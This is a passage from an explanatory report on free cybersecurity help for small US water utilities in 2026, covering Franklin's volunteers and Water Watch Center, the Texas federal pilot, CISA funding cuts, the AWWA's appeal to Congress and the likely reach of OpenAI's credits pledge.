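Franklin had recruited about 450 volunteers, according to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*, but used only 27 of them, or 6%, by Cybersecurity Dive's count. Braun said that volunteers were "beating down our doors" for more assignments. The bottleneck seems to have been finding utilities with time to accept help and matching them with the right volunteer. Some utilities left the program because they had to deal with lead pipes or PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that can contaminate drinking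 water.

Franklin also examined security companies' offers of free services to water utilities and found most of them useless. Braun called them "free like a puppy". A utility might have to buy an expensive device to get free software licences, or pay a consultant to interpret the results of free monitoring. Utilities had been under pressure to explain why they turned down such offers, and these costs were often a good reason.

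### Paying companies to keep watch

A volunteer who visits occasionally can fix an obvious security flaw but can't watch a network every night. Even if Franklin had deployed all 450 volunteers, it would have had only one for every 100 small community water systems. Franklin and the NRWA therefore launched the Water Watch Center on 7 August 2026, less than two weeks after the attacks in Minnesota. The center pays companies to monitor networks continuously.

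The centre offers managed detection and response to any water utility that serves fewer than 10,000 people. An outside firm watches the utility's network and acts on intrusions. Franklin pays the firms, starting with five that already had water utilities as customers: Defendify, Legato Security, L1 Secure, Rapid7 and Sentinel Technologies. The firms provide the service in slightly different ways, and Franklin wants to find out which works best.

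Cybersecurity Dive reports that Franklin's volunteers help connect utilities to the service, because making that connection turned out to be one of the most expensive parts of the process. When a firm's software detects a possible attack or vulnerability, the firm alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can then fix the problem or ask for a volunteer. The firms also share what they learn with the NRWA, which plans to pass it on to WaterISAC once the data no longer identifies individual utilities.

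This arrangement still leaves much of the response to the utility. A volunteer could talk an employee through a repair, but someone might still have to drive to the pump. Franklin's staff recently met with a utility that had only two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Braun said such a place could receive alerts all day but "there's nobody to go do anything with it".

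The service might also have missed the July attacks. Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group told SiliconANGLE (*DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities*, 2026) that monitoring designed for office computers may not detect someone connecting directly to a controller. He thought the service would be valuable only if it could also monitor the operational equipment. If a controller had its own cellular modem, software on the town hall's network would probably not have detected the connection.

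### The first 15 weeks

The centre published its first figures on 20 November. Teale's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026) reports that more than 100 systems had contacted the centre and that utilities in 26 states had signed up. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026) gives a slightly lower number of contacts and adds that the first systems were already being monitored around the clock.

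This figure counts the utilities that contacted the centre, not those it protects. The headline of Geller (2026), *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, could refer to 26 utilities or to all of those that made contact. MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026) combines utilities that had expressed interest with those already receiving help. None of these accounts gives the number under monitoring. If the same share of contacts led to monitoring as interest forms led to completed courses in the training pilot, about 40 utilities would end up with monitoring. The true share could easily be higher, because monitoring demands less of staff than a course does.

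About 45,000 community water systems are small enough to qualify, so 100 is roughly 0.2% of them. At the pace of the first 15 weeks, the centre would take about 130 years to hear from them all. New programmes often start slowly, and Franklin had limited money for monitoring. But the centre was free, opened while the attacks were in the news and was backed by an association that utilities trust. If it drew only about 100 inquiries with those advantages, a technology company offering credits through a web form may find small water systems hard to recruit.

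Braun wants to reach "tens of thousands" of utilities, which would take much more money. Craigslist founder Craig Newmark provided the initial funds, and in August Braun was waiting to hear about two other large grants. He said the federal government would eventually have to pay. Congress already funds help for rural water systems through a contract with the NRWA, and he thinks it could simply increase the amount. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SiliconANGLE that towns shouldn't have to rely on philanthropy for basic security.

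Small utilities can get warnings for free, too. In July, WaterISAC (2026) began offering a year's free membership to NRWA members that serve fewer than 10,000 people, if they apply by 31 December. The previous limit was 3,300 people.

### The federal pilot in Texas

In late summer 2026 the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that also relies on free services from private companies. It connects Texas water utilities with security firms. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks and Dragos, are providing services, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems*. OpenAI is not among them. Texas Cyber Command, which the state created in 2025 to defend its governments from cyberattacks, oversees the work, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners.

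The White House had been developing the pilot for months before the July attacks, particularly for systems with few security staff (Conduit Street, *Feds Set to Unveil Cyber Program for Water Utilities*, 2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said lessons from Texas would guide any expansion to other states and rural communities.

One advantage of the approach is that the companies have tools and experts most towns could never afford. Another is that the administration doesn't have to wait for Congress to approve new funding for their services. A state agency may also know its utilities better than the federal government does. Bobby Suber, who works on government technology at the AI search company Elastic, told Smart Cities Dive that asking every local organization to hire more analysts and buy its own tools "doesn't scale". A representative of Dragos, one of the participating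 companies, said the pilot would give operators direct access to expertise.

Franklin's findings about free offers suggest that a Texas utility should ask whether it must buy a device before using the service, who will interpret the results, and what the service will cost after the pilot ends. Axios and Smart Cities Dive reported the launch but didn't give the number of participating utilities or a plan for funding the service afterwards. The number of utilities that fixed something would be a better measure of the pilot than the number that joined.

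On the same day as the Texas launch, the EPA announced nearly $12 million in grants to ten water systems, which can use the money to prepare for extreme weather as well as cyberattacks. Recipients include San Diego and Denver Water. The grants are for midsize and large systems, so a town like Braham would not qualify.

### What the federal government stopped paying for

While the administration was developing the Texas pilot, it was withdrawing money from an existing source of help. In 2025, CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC. CISA stopped helping to fund this shared service and moved to a model based on grants, free tools and direct assistance.

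Direct assistance can work very well, as it did in Littleton, and a federal agency can draw on intelligence that a nonprofit may never see. But the new model is short of staff and grants because the administration has cut CISA's workforce and has not sought to renew the main grant programme for state and local governments.

The Center for Internet Security said that MS-ISAC provided services the federal government did not, and warned that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. The center lost the funding, so it has an interest in making this case. The Cyber Readiness Institute similarly concluded from its training pilot that the utilities' staffing problems would get worse as CISA relied more on its own free services and groups that provide hands-on help received less money.

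Water Online (2026) reported that New York State offers more than 150 water systems grants of $50,000 for security assessments and $100,000 for upgrades. The state first set aside $2.5 million and later raised this to $9 million. That is about $60,000 per system, so most could not receive both grants in full. But towns can spend the grants on equipment or labour, which they cannot do with OpenAI's credits.

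### The water industry's appeal to Congress

On 5 August, the American Water Works Association, the largest association of water professionals, wrote to the leaders of both houses of Congress to ask for more support. Its requests included renewing the state and local grant programme, extending for ten years the law that protects companies when they share information about threats, and encouraging more utilities to join WaterISAC (AWWA, 2026).

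Another measure on its list would add cybersecurity to the Agriculture Department's circuit rider programme, which sends travelling specialists to help rural water systems. This may be the most useful proposal for a town with two operators, since a circuit rider can unplug the modem in person. The Cyber Readiness Institute recommended the same change because the riders already know the utilities. NRWA (2024) announced a one-year study of cybersecurity circuit riders with the White House and the Agriculture Department, beginning in November 2024, so the idea had some federal support before the July attacks.

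AWWA estimates that utilities need $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion over the next 25 years to meet critical needs. That is about $90 billion a year, and cybersecurity is a growing part of the cost. A town council that spends its limited money on a broken water main rather than cybersecurity is making much the same choice as the utilities that dropped out of Franklin to deal with lead pipes.

The appeal's overall effect on Congress is unclear. The information-sharing law, for example, was still on a temporary extension due to expire in December. The Texas pilot and the EPA grants came soon after the letter, but neither is good evidence that the appeal worked, because the White House had planned the pilot before the letter and the grants came from an existing programme.

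### What this means for OpenAI's six months

OpenAI's credits reduce or remove the cost of using its models. Lack of money was the second most common obstacle in the training survey, but respondents probably lacked money for much more than software. The pledge's training and technical support could help with the lack of guidance, and so could the models, by explaining warnings in plain language. The most common obstacle, a lack of security staff, would remain unless OpenAI or someone else also supplied people to do the work.

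The timetable is another difficulty. The training course was supposed to take six weeks, but most utilities took much longer. A water system that gets access to Daybreak in January will have about two months to learn the tools, find its problems and fix them before OpenAI's target date. Fixes may also have to wait for the system's vendor or for a season when it can safely stop a pump.

Franklin's experience gives some reason for optimism, because its volunteers made useful changes in a handful of meetings, and a changed password keeps working after the volunteer leaves. A utility could likewise use Daybreak for one job, such as finding equipment that outsiders can reach, with an expert on the phone. Six months would be enough for that, and the town wouldn't need to keep paying for the model afterwards.

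But a job that small would use very little credit. If 100 water systems each used $20,000, that would be $2 million, or 0.2% of the pledge. OpenAI could therefore meet its six-month target with large utilities, governments and banks, even if hardly any small water systems took part.

OpenAI could reach more small water systems through organizations they already trust. It reaches banks this way through its alliance with the community bankers' association, and it could reach water systems through the rural water associations. A monitoring firm could also use the models on behalf of many utilities, so that each town wouldn't have to learn to use them. The firm would have to join OpenAI's partner programme, and it is unclear whether a town's credits could pay for the work.
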